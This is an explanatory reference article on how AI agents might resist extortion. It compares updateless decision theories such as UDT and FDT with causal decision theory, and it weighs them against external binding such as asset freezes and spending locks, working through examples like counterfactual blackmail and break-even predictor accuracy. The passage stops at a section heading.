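# Updateless reasoning and external binding against extortion in AI agents

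## Extortion, commitment and updateless choice

Extortion is demanding a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. Familiar cases include kidnapping for ransom and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI agents, meaning software systems that act with some independence on behalf of a person or company, can also become victims once they hold money or control accounts. Unlike a human victim, an AI agent can be copied, and a threatener who gets a copy of its program may be able to work out how it would respond before making any threat.

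The usual protection against extortion is to take away the victim's ability to pay. Governments freeze assets or forbid ransoms, and companies send negotiators who have no authority over the money. Decision theorists, who study how agents should choose, have proposed that an agent could instead decide how it will respond to every possible threat before any threat arrives, and then stick to those decisions. They call this way of choosing updateless. If such an agent refuses demands on its own, and threateners know that it does, then freezes and bans may be unnecessary for it. Whether they are depends on what makes a refusal effective and what counts as extortion.

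### Extortion and trade

Every bargain contains a mild threat, since a seller who names a price implies that he will keep the goods if the buyer refuses. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing outcomes. The first is the default, which is what happens if the threatener does nothing. If the threatener makes a threat instead, the target can surrender or resist. If the target resists, the threatener can carry out the threat or drop it.

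In this scheme, a threat meets three conditions: surrender is the threatener's best outcome, surrender is worse for the target than the default, and carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it or never making it. Extortion adds the condition that carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer where he started, whereas an extortionist makes a threat only to force a surrender, and acting on it leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met. A reputation for paying helps a buyer by attracting sellers but harms a target of extortion by attracting threats.

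The definition's weak point is the default, because the parties often disagree about what it is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that any country may station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as the extortionist. Philosophers of coercion have the same problem with a shopkeeper who won't give his goods away, since a customer who wants them for free might call this a threat to withhold them. Gorr's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, avoids that result by counting only the threatener's possible acts, and not his omissions, when setting the baseline. The definition also doesn't track fairness, since many civil rights boycotts would count as extortion under some defaults. An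 agent with a rule against giving in to extortion therefore needs a view about defaults before it can apply the rule, and if that view is bad, it would refuse ordinary trades.

### The virus example

The standard example in this literature has a clear default. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it counterfactual blackmail, although blackmail strictly means a threat to reveal information. An AI agent has become rich trading on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty obtains the agent's source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent within that day will stop it. The researcher is very averse to risk, so he releases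 the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

| Outcome | Agent ($ million) | Researcher ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher does not release the virus | 0 | 0 |
| He releases it and the agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| He releases it and the agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

Most extortionists who meet a refusal must still decide whether to carry out a threat that is also harmful to themselves, so the target can hope that they will back down. Here the virus activates by itself after release, so the researcher has nothing left to decide and the target cannot call a bluff.

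Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the modern academic standard. The agent receives a message proving that the virus is out, and nothing it does now can change that. It will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher has read the agent's code and can predict this, so he releases the virus. If the code had led the agent to refuse, he would have predicted losing $150 million himself and left the virus alone.

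The agent loses $100 million because it will pay to avoid a larger loss and the researcher can foresee this. Yet someone who uses CDT to decide what kind of agent to send into this situation will build one that refuses to pay. A CDT agent that expects a researcher to steal its code will even pay to commit itself to refusing, if it can do so before the theft.

### Giving up an option

Economists had studied this kind of commitment long before anyone applied it to AI. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiating party can gain by destroying some of its own options, because freedom "may be freedom to capitulate". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory and then repeatedly saw it used in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

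His main illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. The buyer can't simply refuse to go above $16,000, because the seller knows he would pay more if he had to. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he won't pay it and never incurs the forfeit. Once the seller sees the bet, the only options left are to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

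Schelling also pointed out how such a device can fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, adding that otherwise he will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The bet moves the negotiation to another person, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. And if the seller never learns about the device, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility".

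For a target of extortion, the equivalent is external binding, a constraint outside the agent's own reasoning that stops it from conceding. One form is an asset freeze, in which a court, bank or government blocks the target's funds so the target cannot move them. Another is a spending lock, in which the owner sets rules on the account in advance, such as a ceiling on transfers, a waiting period or a second signature. Against the virus, a two-day delay on large transfers would be enough, since the agent has only one day to pay.

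A negotiator without authority can talk to the threatener but cannot hand over the money. In Schelling's example, a buyer's board of directors has approved $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI equivalent would be an agent that reads and answers the messages while someone else controls the account. A legal ban makes payment an offence, and it resembles Schelling's case of a government whose negotiators cannot depart from a position the legislature has fixed by law. But a ban only adds a penalty for paying, and the agent can still reach the money. An agent that followed CDT would still pay the researcher if it expected the penalty to be less than $50 million, the gap between the two losses. A public vow is weaker still. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a target who announces that she will never give in makes conceding worse for herself, because she would lose credibility.

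An agent that rewrites its own code so that it always refuses to pay is a borderline case of external binding. No outsider enforces the refusal, so in that sense the constraint is internal. But the reasoning that would have favoured payment no longer affects the agent's choice when the demand arrives, much as if the agent had locked the account. A CDT agent will make this change if it acts before the researcher obtains its code.

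The power to bind itself does not protect a CDT agent, at least against a threatener who already has its code. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code, and the agent can still rewrite itself to refuse payment before he decides whether to release the virus. An agent disposed to do this would fare well, because the researcher could deduce it from the original code and would stay away. The CDT agent declines to rewrite itself because it reasons that no edit now can influence a prediction based on its old code. If that code leads the researcher to expect refusal, the agent is safe without the edit. If it leads him to expect payment, the virus is coming anyway, and an edited agent would lose $150 million where an unedited one would lose $100 million. On one way of drawing the causal relations, the agent would pay $49 million to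 avoid the edit.

### Policies and updateless choice

Decision theorists who want an agent to refuse without such devices have it choose a policy instead of a single action. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In the virus example, the only observation that matters is the researcher's message, so the agent compares two policies, paying if the message comes and refusing if it comes.

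An updateful agent chooses the act that looks best given everything it has observed, including any threat. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy whatever happens.

| | Updateful choice | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent selects | An act | A policy |
| Beliefs it relies on | Those it holds after the message | Those it held before any message |
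| Comparison, with a perfect predictor | Pay (−100) or refuse (−150) | Policy of paying (−100) or policy of refusing (0) |
| What it does if the message comes | Pays | Refuses |

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. Before it receives any input, the agent computes for every policy f the expected utility

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes E, M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to outcome E if it implements f, and U(E) is how much it values that outcome. It keeps the policy f\* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f\*(X), with no further calculation of expected utility. In the virus example the loss of 150 gets no weight under the policy of refusing, because a researcher who predicts perfectly never releases the virus against an agent that refuses.

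An updateless agent does not doubt the message, but uses it only to find which entry of its policy applies. In most situations, it acts the same as an agent that updates. Both take an umbrella when they see rain, because the rain does not depend on what the agent would do about it. Their choices can differ when somebody else acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, as the researcher does. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes these theories as designed for problems in which the payoff may depend on what the agent would do under any input, including inputs it never receives.

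Two theories build on this idea. Wei Dai set out the first in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. In this theory, which others came to call updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent selects a policy and considers everything that depends on the output of its decision algorithm, including what happens in other programs that compute the same output. UDT handles Retro Blackmail because it considers those other programs. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT with policy selection would refuse in the original virus case but still pay in the variant, since it would still treat the researcher's old copy as independent.

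Dai's first version of UDT chose the best output for the input it received, without comparing whole policies, so its choices on different inputs could fail to coordinate. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives an example in which an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side chooses differently. The first version could settle on $10, depending on its prior beliefs. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and always takes $20.

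The second theory is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent chooses the best output for its decision function, counting the effects everywhere that function is run or predicted. FDT is updateless too in the form they prefer, in which the agent compares policies. They hold that FDT agents resist extortion without needing binding precommitments, which take foresight and can use up resources. If they are right, an FDT agent does not need a frozen account. They acknowledge, however, that they had no satisfactory explanation of how an agent should reason about what would follow if its decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

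### What a refusal needs in order to deter

Refusing deters extortion only if three conditions hold. The agent must be willing to refuse when the demand arrives, even though it has the money and knows that refusing risks a larger loss. It must keep refusing under pressure, such as when the deadline approaches, the threatener lowers his price, or he argues that this case is an exception. And the threatener must expect all of this before he acts. If the researcher releases the virus before learning that the agent will refuse, each of them loses $150 million.

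While an account is frozen, the agent has nothing to hand over, so the freeze both ensures refusal and removes the pressure on the agent. The owner still has to make the freeze known. Updateless reasoning directly provides only the decision to refuse. Whether an actual agent would stick to that decision depends on how faithfully it carries out the reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein assume the threatener's foresight by giving him the agent's source code and perfect predictions. A threatener who predicts less reliably might release the virus against an agent that was always going to refuse.

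## The case that an updateless agent refuses without being bound

Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein all hold that an agent can refuse extortion by reasoning alone. In their account, the CDT agent in the virus example pays because it decides whether to pay only after the researcher has acted on his forecast of its choice. An agent that considers his foresight will refuse even with $100 million in its account and nobody blocking the transfer. To do so, it has to choose among policies and treat the researcher's prediction as the output of the same algorithm that produces its own choice.

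### Choosing among policies

In the virus example, the agent can pay or keep its money whether or not the message comes, so it has four possible policies. The two that involve sending money when no message has come do no better than paying only on demand. Paying only on demand loses $100 million because the researcher foresees the payment, while never paying loses nothing. The agent therefore adopts refusal, and if a message arrives anyway, it refuses without comparing the $100 million and $150 million losses again.

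This last step is hard to accept because the agent seems to ignore something it knows. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the message or is only part of the researcher's prediction. To predict the agent, the researcher has to work out what it would do on seeing the message. A perfect prediction follows the same reasoning from the same input, so it must reach the same answer as the agent. If that answer is to pay, the researcher releases the virus.

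They also give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a policy in advance can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, so it loses nothing by choosing this way. An agent that decides only after observing can't always imitate a policy chosen beforehand. Where the two methods differ, the agent that chose a policy does better, at least as judged by its beliefs before it observed anything.

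Yudkowsky and Soares add that if an agent would gladly bind itself in advance to refuse, it has reason to act as though it had, because other people respond to what it predictably does. They also think that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A target that pays when asked would be better off if no message could reach it, and might spend money to make itself unreachable, while a target that refuses has no need to avoid messages. But their main argument is that agents that reason this way get more of what they want. Critics reply that this doesn't make it rational to refuse once the virus has been released.

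Their own version of the example, Mechanical Blackmail, allows for mistakes. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. Her computer program will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. An agent that always refuses then loses $900 on average, while one that always pays loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare errors and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. It would pay if she erred often enough, whereas a frozen account blocks payment at any error rate.

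### Why the prediction changes with the policy

Comparing policies helps only if the agent believes that a different policy would have led to a different prediction. In the original virus case, ordinary cause and effect can justify this belief, since the agent's code determines its policy and the researcher reads the code. The belief is harder to justify when the prediction comes from an old copy of the code, or from a separate machine that the agent's present choice cannot affect.

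A standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players are identical programs and both know it. A CDT agent assumes some fixed probability p that its copy will cooperate. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But the CDT agent's calculation includes outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen. An agent that treats both moves as outputs of one algorithm compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

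Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent weighing an option should imagine its algorithm giving a different output everywhere it runs, not just on its own hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between these outputs subjunctive dependence, and they illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum being different on one must imagine it being different on both. An FDT agent treats the researcher's prediction of its choice the same way, as something that would be different if the choice were different.

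The agent must not extend this to every correlation between its choices and the world. Soares and Fallenstein show the danger with a case they call Evidential Blackmail, in which a researcher tries to trick the agent into paying him. This is not extortion, since he threatens no harm. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will hit a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if he asked. He asks only if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. His message explains all this.

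Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. An agent that follows EDT pays, because once the message has come, paying would mean that there is no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, since the agent's algorithm affects whether the researcher sends the message, not whether there is a scandal. An agent with a policy of paying hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and loses $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses only the $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

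Dai's 2009 theory combined policy selection with this kind of dependence. Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by overall policy. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently reaching the point about algorithms.

### The missing account of dependence

The gap Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their theory arises because a deterministic program gives only one output for a given input. Asking what would follow from a different output therefore means reasoning from a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of making this question precise and found neither satisfactory.

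One way is to extend the causal diagrams that statisticians use, adding a node for the agent's algorithm with arrows to everything that depends on it. Whoever draws the diagram must then find every copy of the algorithm in the world, including copies that are disguised or written in other programming languages. Partial resemblance is harder to handle. Soares and Fallenstein could say what the diagram should look like for an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time, but not how to derive it from a description of the world. They had no general treatment of agents that act on an imperfect model of the target, as any actual extortionist probably would.

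The other way uses mathematical proof instead of the diagram. The algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and searches for a proof that if the agent adopts the policy, the outcome follows. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to the stolen-code case with the outcomes 0, −100 and −150, starting with 0. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays receives the threat. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, since the copy in the researcher's hands would also refuse and he would not release the virus. The algorithm therefore refuses.

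No real computer could run this procedure, because it must determine whether proofs exist. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they meant the procedure to define the best policy, not to serve as a practical program. Its need for certainty is a more serious limit in extortion cases. If the researcher predicts correctly 95% of the time, no proof shows that refusing leads to an outcome of 0.

The procedure can also choose badly when it does find proofs. In one game, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict his choice, so he writes 9. The agent does predict it and writes 1. A threatener who went ahead whatever he expected the agent to do would be in the human's position.

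Yudkowsky and Soares did not solve the problem either. Their equation for FDT takes the diagram of dependencies as given, and they call working it out from observation perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. So an agent could plausibly manage with rough judgements, but this doesn't tell a developer how to make those judgements reliable.

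A later attempt uses mechanised causal graphs. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable in a causal diagram a companion variable, its mechanism, which fixes how the ordinary variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind an agent's decision D is its decision rule R, which in a problem with one decision is the same thing as its policy. A CDT agent and an FDT agent then maximise different quantities:

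- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

Here E[U | …] is expected utility, and "do" means setting a variable from outside and tracing the effects. In the virus example, the CDT agent takes the message as given and varies only its act. The FDT agent varies the rule, so the researcher's prediction and the release of the virus vary with it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the agent must both switch from D to R and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Choosing a rule while taking the message as given would generally lead to the same choice as before.

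This makes updateless choice precise but leaves the notion of dependence informal. For an FDT agent, the arrows in the diagram must stand for logical consequences as well as physical ones. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would discover them. They suggest that an updateless form of EDT is probably an adequate substitute. Such an agent needs only statistics on how agents with various decision rules have fared. For extortion, it would need records of how often known payers and known refusers were threatened and how much each group lost. In most settings, nobody has such records for AI agents.

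### Binding that comes too late

The dependence on a shared algorithm matters most in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher already has the agent's original code and the agent can still rewrite itself before he decides. The CDT agent declines to do so because it treats the researcher's copy as beyond its influence. Soares and Fallenstein trace this to a more general weakness. A CDT agent will rewrite itself so that its future self follows the policy that looks best at the time of the rewrite. The rewritten agent refuses threats based on code stolen after the rewrite, but it still pays if the code was stolen earlier, because it treated the old copy as fixed when it rewrote itself.

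A CDT agent therefore won't turn itself into an updateless agent of the kind Dai described, however capable it becomes, so someone has to build such an agent.

An agent that recognises the shared algorithm reasons that the copy in the researcher's hands will face the same choice about rewriting and reach the same conclusion. If the agent rewrites itself, the researcher will have predicted this from the old code and will stay away. An updateless agent doesn't need the rewrite. When Soares and Fallenstein ran their proof-based procedure on this case without letting the agent modify itself, the agent still refused. The researcher could already find that refusal in the stolen code.

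The two ingredients do different work, which shows when an agent has only one of them:

| Agent | Virus case, no chance to rewrite | Retro Blackmail, a chance to rewrite after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Declines the rewrite and pays |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses | Pays |
| Recognises the shared algorithm but updates on the message | Pays | Rewrites itself to refuse |
| UDT or FDT | Refuses | Refuses without a rewrite |

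The third row applies MacDermott and colleagues' definition of an updateful FDT agent to the virus, a case they don't discuss. Such an agent understands that the researcher's copy will do what it does, but once it has seen the message, it treats the release as settled and pays. It can protect itself only if it has a chance to rewrite before the message arrives.

External binding also depends on timing. Suppose an agent would pay, but its owner freezes its account after the researcher has stolen the code and before he decides whether to release the virus. If the researcher learns of the freeze, or could foresee it, he has no reason to release the virus. If he relies on the old code alone, he releases the virus, and the agent loses $150 million instead of the $100 million it would have lost without the freeze. A freeze imposed after the release can only increase the loss from this threat, though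 it might discourage the next threatener. An updateless agent avoids this problem because anyone who has ever held its code could have predicted that it would refuse.

But this is true only if the stolen code was already updateless. Suppose the owner replaces a CDT agent with an updateless one after the theft, and the researcher doesn't know. He then bases his prediction on the stolen CDT code, which pays, so the virus is coming whatever the new agent's policy is. By its own reasoning, the new agent should pay, since $100 million is the smaller loss. Updateless reasoning installed late can therefore fail as a freeze does, but the updateless agent can still pay to limit the damage.

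### Costless commitment

The practical appeal of this view is that the agent gets the benefits of commitment without a commitment device. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) calls this "costless commitment". An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor treats its decision process as at least as visible as a public commitment, and does what it would have wanted to commit to.

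Topper qualifies the claim by saying that commitment of this kind is a matter of degree and works better the better the opponent can predict the agent. His example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to town only if he believes its promise to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. If the driver can judge correctly 70% of the time whether the agent will keep its word, an agent that would pay loses $300,700 on average, while a CDT agent, which wouldn't pay once it was safely in town, loses $700,000.

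The FDT agent does much better, but a contract that the driver could check and enforce would get the agent home every time for $1,000. With a driver this fallible, relying on the agent's disposition instead costs $299,700 more on average, so the agent would do well to pay a good deal for the contract.

Topper also tested FDT in simulated populations. Agents played a game many times. The program then copied 1% of them, favouring high scorers, and removed 1%, favouring low scorers. It also changed the type of 0.1% at random, so a type that had died out could reappear.

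The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. The 10,000 agents included FDT agents, agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected, which stood in for CDT. Each player received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. They averaged 6.8 points in the first generation, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and came to dominate over 750 generations.

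The advantage depended on how well the agents could read each other and on how common FDT agents were. When signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to win at about 65%. When defectors started with about nine-tenths of the population, FDT agents began cooperating with each other only once random changes of type had made the two groups roughly equal in number. Without those changes, the ratio stayed near nine to one.

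The second game was a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The agent sees two boxes. One always holds 1,000, and the other holds 10,000 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box behind when it sees both full. A CDT agent that sees both full takes both, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty. When the predictor was right 99% of the time, an FDT agent could expect 9,910 per round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT took over even when the whole starting population was CDT. Topper then randomized the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the rewards at stake, an FDT agent takes both boxes too, and the two types do equally well.

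In the last game, each player tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population and CDT agents at 22%. This result is weaker evidence about the theories, because Topper programmed his CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average. He acknowledges that this made them rather shallow.

No player in the three games can threaten another with harm, so the simulations don't show whether a policy of refusing extortion reduces the number of threats. The Newcomb game comes closest, since the predictor acts on a forecast of what the agent would do after seeing something. But the predictor loses nothing by a mistake and has no reason to choose its targets, whereas an extortionist profits from agents that pay and would look for them. Topper also built the dependence between FDT agents into the program, so they never had to discover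 it. His CDT agents had no way to bind themselves in any of the games, so he did not test whether FDT would do as well as a CDT agent with a spending lock that its opponents could see.

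## The case that a threatener must be able to see the refusal coming

Topper's FDT agents beat their rivals only when other players could read them well enough. Similarly, refusing protects a target of extortion only if the threatener expects the refusal. Proponents of this argument can accept that an updateless agent refuses a perfect predictor, but they object that the agent's reasoning does not deter threateners who cannot observe it.

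Schwarz rejects FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but he accepts that FDT agents face less blackmail when others know that they follow it. In his example, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and Donald would lose more by exposing her than by paying. Schwarz says that Donald would be better off if he were irrational and Stormy knew it.

The threatener's predictions need not be perfect, however. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that these problems arise only with perfect predictors. In their example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, the agent averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. Cooperating has the higher average as long as the programmers are right more than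 75% of the time. A similar calculation gives the accuracy at which refusing extortion becomes worthwhile. Unless the text names a source, the formulas and figures below are this reference's own calculations.

### The break-even accuracy

Let a be the probability that the threatener correctly predicts whether the target would pay. Suppose he makes the threat if and only if he expects payment. Let D be the demand and H the harm the target suffers if it refuses.

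A target with a policy of paying receives the threat when the threatener reads it correctly, which happens with probability a, and it then loses D. A target with a policy of refusing receives the threat only when he misreads it, with probability 1 − a, and it then loses H. Their average losses are:

- paying: aD
- refusing: (1 − a)H

Refusing is better when (1 − a)H is less than aD, which rearranges to

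a > H / (H + D).

In the virus example, H is $150 million and D is $100 million, so the threatener must be right more than 60% of the time.

| Accuracy | Average loss from paying ($ million) | Average loss from refusing ($ million) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | Pay |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 75 | 37.5 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 90 | 15 | Refuse |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | Refuse |

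At an accuracy of 0.5, the threatener threatens payers and refusers equally often, and refusers lose more each time. An updateless agent compares the average losses from paying and refusing, so it adopts the policy of paying. When the message arrives, it pays, just as a CDT agent would. An updateless agent therefore refuses only when the threatener can tell refusers from payers.

The threshold rises as the demand shrinks relative to the harm. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and her program would cost the target $1,000,000, so refusing is better only if she predicts correctly more than 99.9% of the time. In Schwarz's main example against FDT, which is more extreme, exposure of an indiscretion would ruin the target, who can prevent it with a single payment of $1. Schwarz describes the blackmailer as extremely reliable but not infallible, and he takes FDT to recommend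 refusal. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusal only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9% of the time, a refuser loses $1,000 on average and a payer about $1, so an FDT agent would pay.

A threatener can still extract money from an updateless agent by asking for less. By the same formula, the agent will adopt a policy of paying any demand below H(1 − a)/a. For a harm of $150 million, the limit is about $16.7 million if the threatener is 90% accurate and about $1.5 million if he is 99% accurate. A CDT agent that has received the message would pay anything up to $150 million. Updateless reasoning thus limits how much an imperfect predictor can extract but doesn't reduce it to zero. The researcher might not bother with the smaller sum, since he would still risk losing $150 million if he misjudged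 the agent. A threatener who would lose less from a refusal would have less reason to hold back.

The agent also has to know how accurate the threatener is. Philosophers usually stipulate this. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, for instance, describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take only one. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would leave. Both believe her predictions are right with probability 0.75, so the box the buyer takes contains 75 cents on average, for an average loss of 25 cents. A CDT buyer purchases anyway, because it treats the contents as fixed and knows that at least one box must contain money.

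A real target has to estimate the threatener's accuracy, and its mistakes can be expensive. In the virus example, a target that believes the researcher is 90% accurate when he is only guessing refuses and loses $75 million on average, $25 million more than if it had paid. A target that makes the opposite mistake pays and loses $90 million on average, when refusing would have lost it $15 million. Underestimating the threatener is therefore the worse error in this example. When the demand is small, overestimating is worse. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target that believes the blackmailer is perfect, when she is right 99% of the time, refuses and loses $10,000 on average instead of $990.

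### Two kinds of mistake

A single accuracy figure assumes that the threatener misreads payers and refusers equally often, which may not be true. The target needs to know how often he threatens each group. Refusing is better when the rate for refusers divided by the rate for payers is less than D/H. In the virus example, refusing is better if he threatens refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers.

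Suppose two threateners each face equal numbers of payers and refusers. A cautious one threatens 30% of the payers and 2% of the refusers. A greedy one threatens 98% of the payers and 70% of the refusers. Each judges 64% of his targets correctly, which is above the break-even point of 60%. But against the cautious threatener, a payer loses $30 million on average and a refuser loses $3 million, so the target should refuse. Against the greedy one, a payer loses $98 million on average and a refuser loses $105 million, so the target should pay.

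A threatener's caution depends largely on how much he would lose if the threat failed. Soares and Fallenstein made their researcher averse to risk. This favours refusal even without his perfect foresight, because he would hold back whenever he was in doubt. A threatener with little to lose would make the threat despite the same doubts.

### When the threatener knows only the base rate

Many threateners can't examine the particular target at all. They know at most the base rate, meaning the share of similar targets that pay. Suppose that the researcher has no access to the agent's code and must rely on this figure. If he thinks that the chance of payment is q, releasing the virus brings him, in millions of dollars,

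100q − 150(1 − q)

on average. This is positive when q is above 0.6. The figure matches the target's break-even accuracy only because the virus costs both sides the same amount. In general, a threatener who loses C when the target refuses will go ahead if q exceeds C/(C + D), assuming that he cares only about his average gain. One who dislikes risk will want a higher q.

If 90% of targets pay, each release brings the threatener $75 million on average, so he threatens everyone. A refuser he can't distinguish from the payers receives as many threats as they do, and loses $150 million each time while they lose $100 million. Its refusal also barely changes his estimate of how many targets pay. Among a thousand targets, one that switches from paying to refusing lowers the payment rate from 90% to 89.9%. If no other target's choice is correlated with its own, an updateless agent in this position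 should pay.

For the same reason, refusers protect the payers who live among them. If only half the targets pay and the researcher can't tell which, the researcher expects to lose $25 million per release and leaves all of them alone. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a similar puzzle among its open questions. A few CDT agents live among agents that follow UDT or timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and nobody can tell which are which. When pairs drawn at random play a single prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better because they defect while the others cooperate. The others cooperate because most of their opponents reason as they do. With extortion, the hidden payer's advantage is smaller. It gets the same protection as the refusers and does better than they do only if a threat comes anyway, when it loses $100 million instead of $150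 million.

Most threateners probably have some evidence about the individual target as well as a base rate, and the two can conflict. In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, the FDT agents combine them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. He points out that when FDT agents are very rare, an opponent may be more likely to be something else even after a signal identifies it as an FDT agent.

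A threatener who reasons like this may threaten a target even when he has correctly read it as a refuser. Suppose that 95% of targets pay, and that the researcher gets a signal that is right 90% of the time about whether a given target would pay. Out of 1,000 targets, the signal marks 45 of the 50 refusers as refusers, but also 95 of the 950 payers. A target marked as a refuser therefore has a 68% chance of paying, so the researcher still releases the virus. The table shows when the signal affects his decision. Between the two percentages in each row, he threatens only the targets marked as payers.

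| Accuracy of the signal | Threatens everyone if payers exceed | Threatens nobody if payers are below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 14% |

The break-even formula applies when the threatener acts on the signal. If payers are common enough that he ignores it, a refuser gains nothing from being legible. With a signal that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a refuser an average loss of $15 million, but if 95% of targets pay, the threatener ignores the signal and the loss is $150 million. How accurate such signals could be for AI agents is an empirical question.

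### A choice that many agents share

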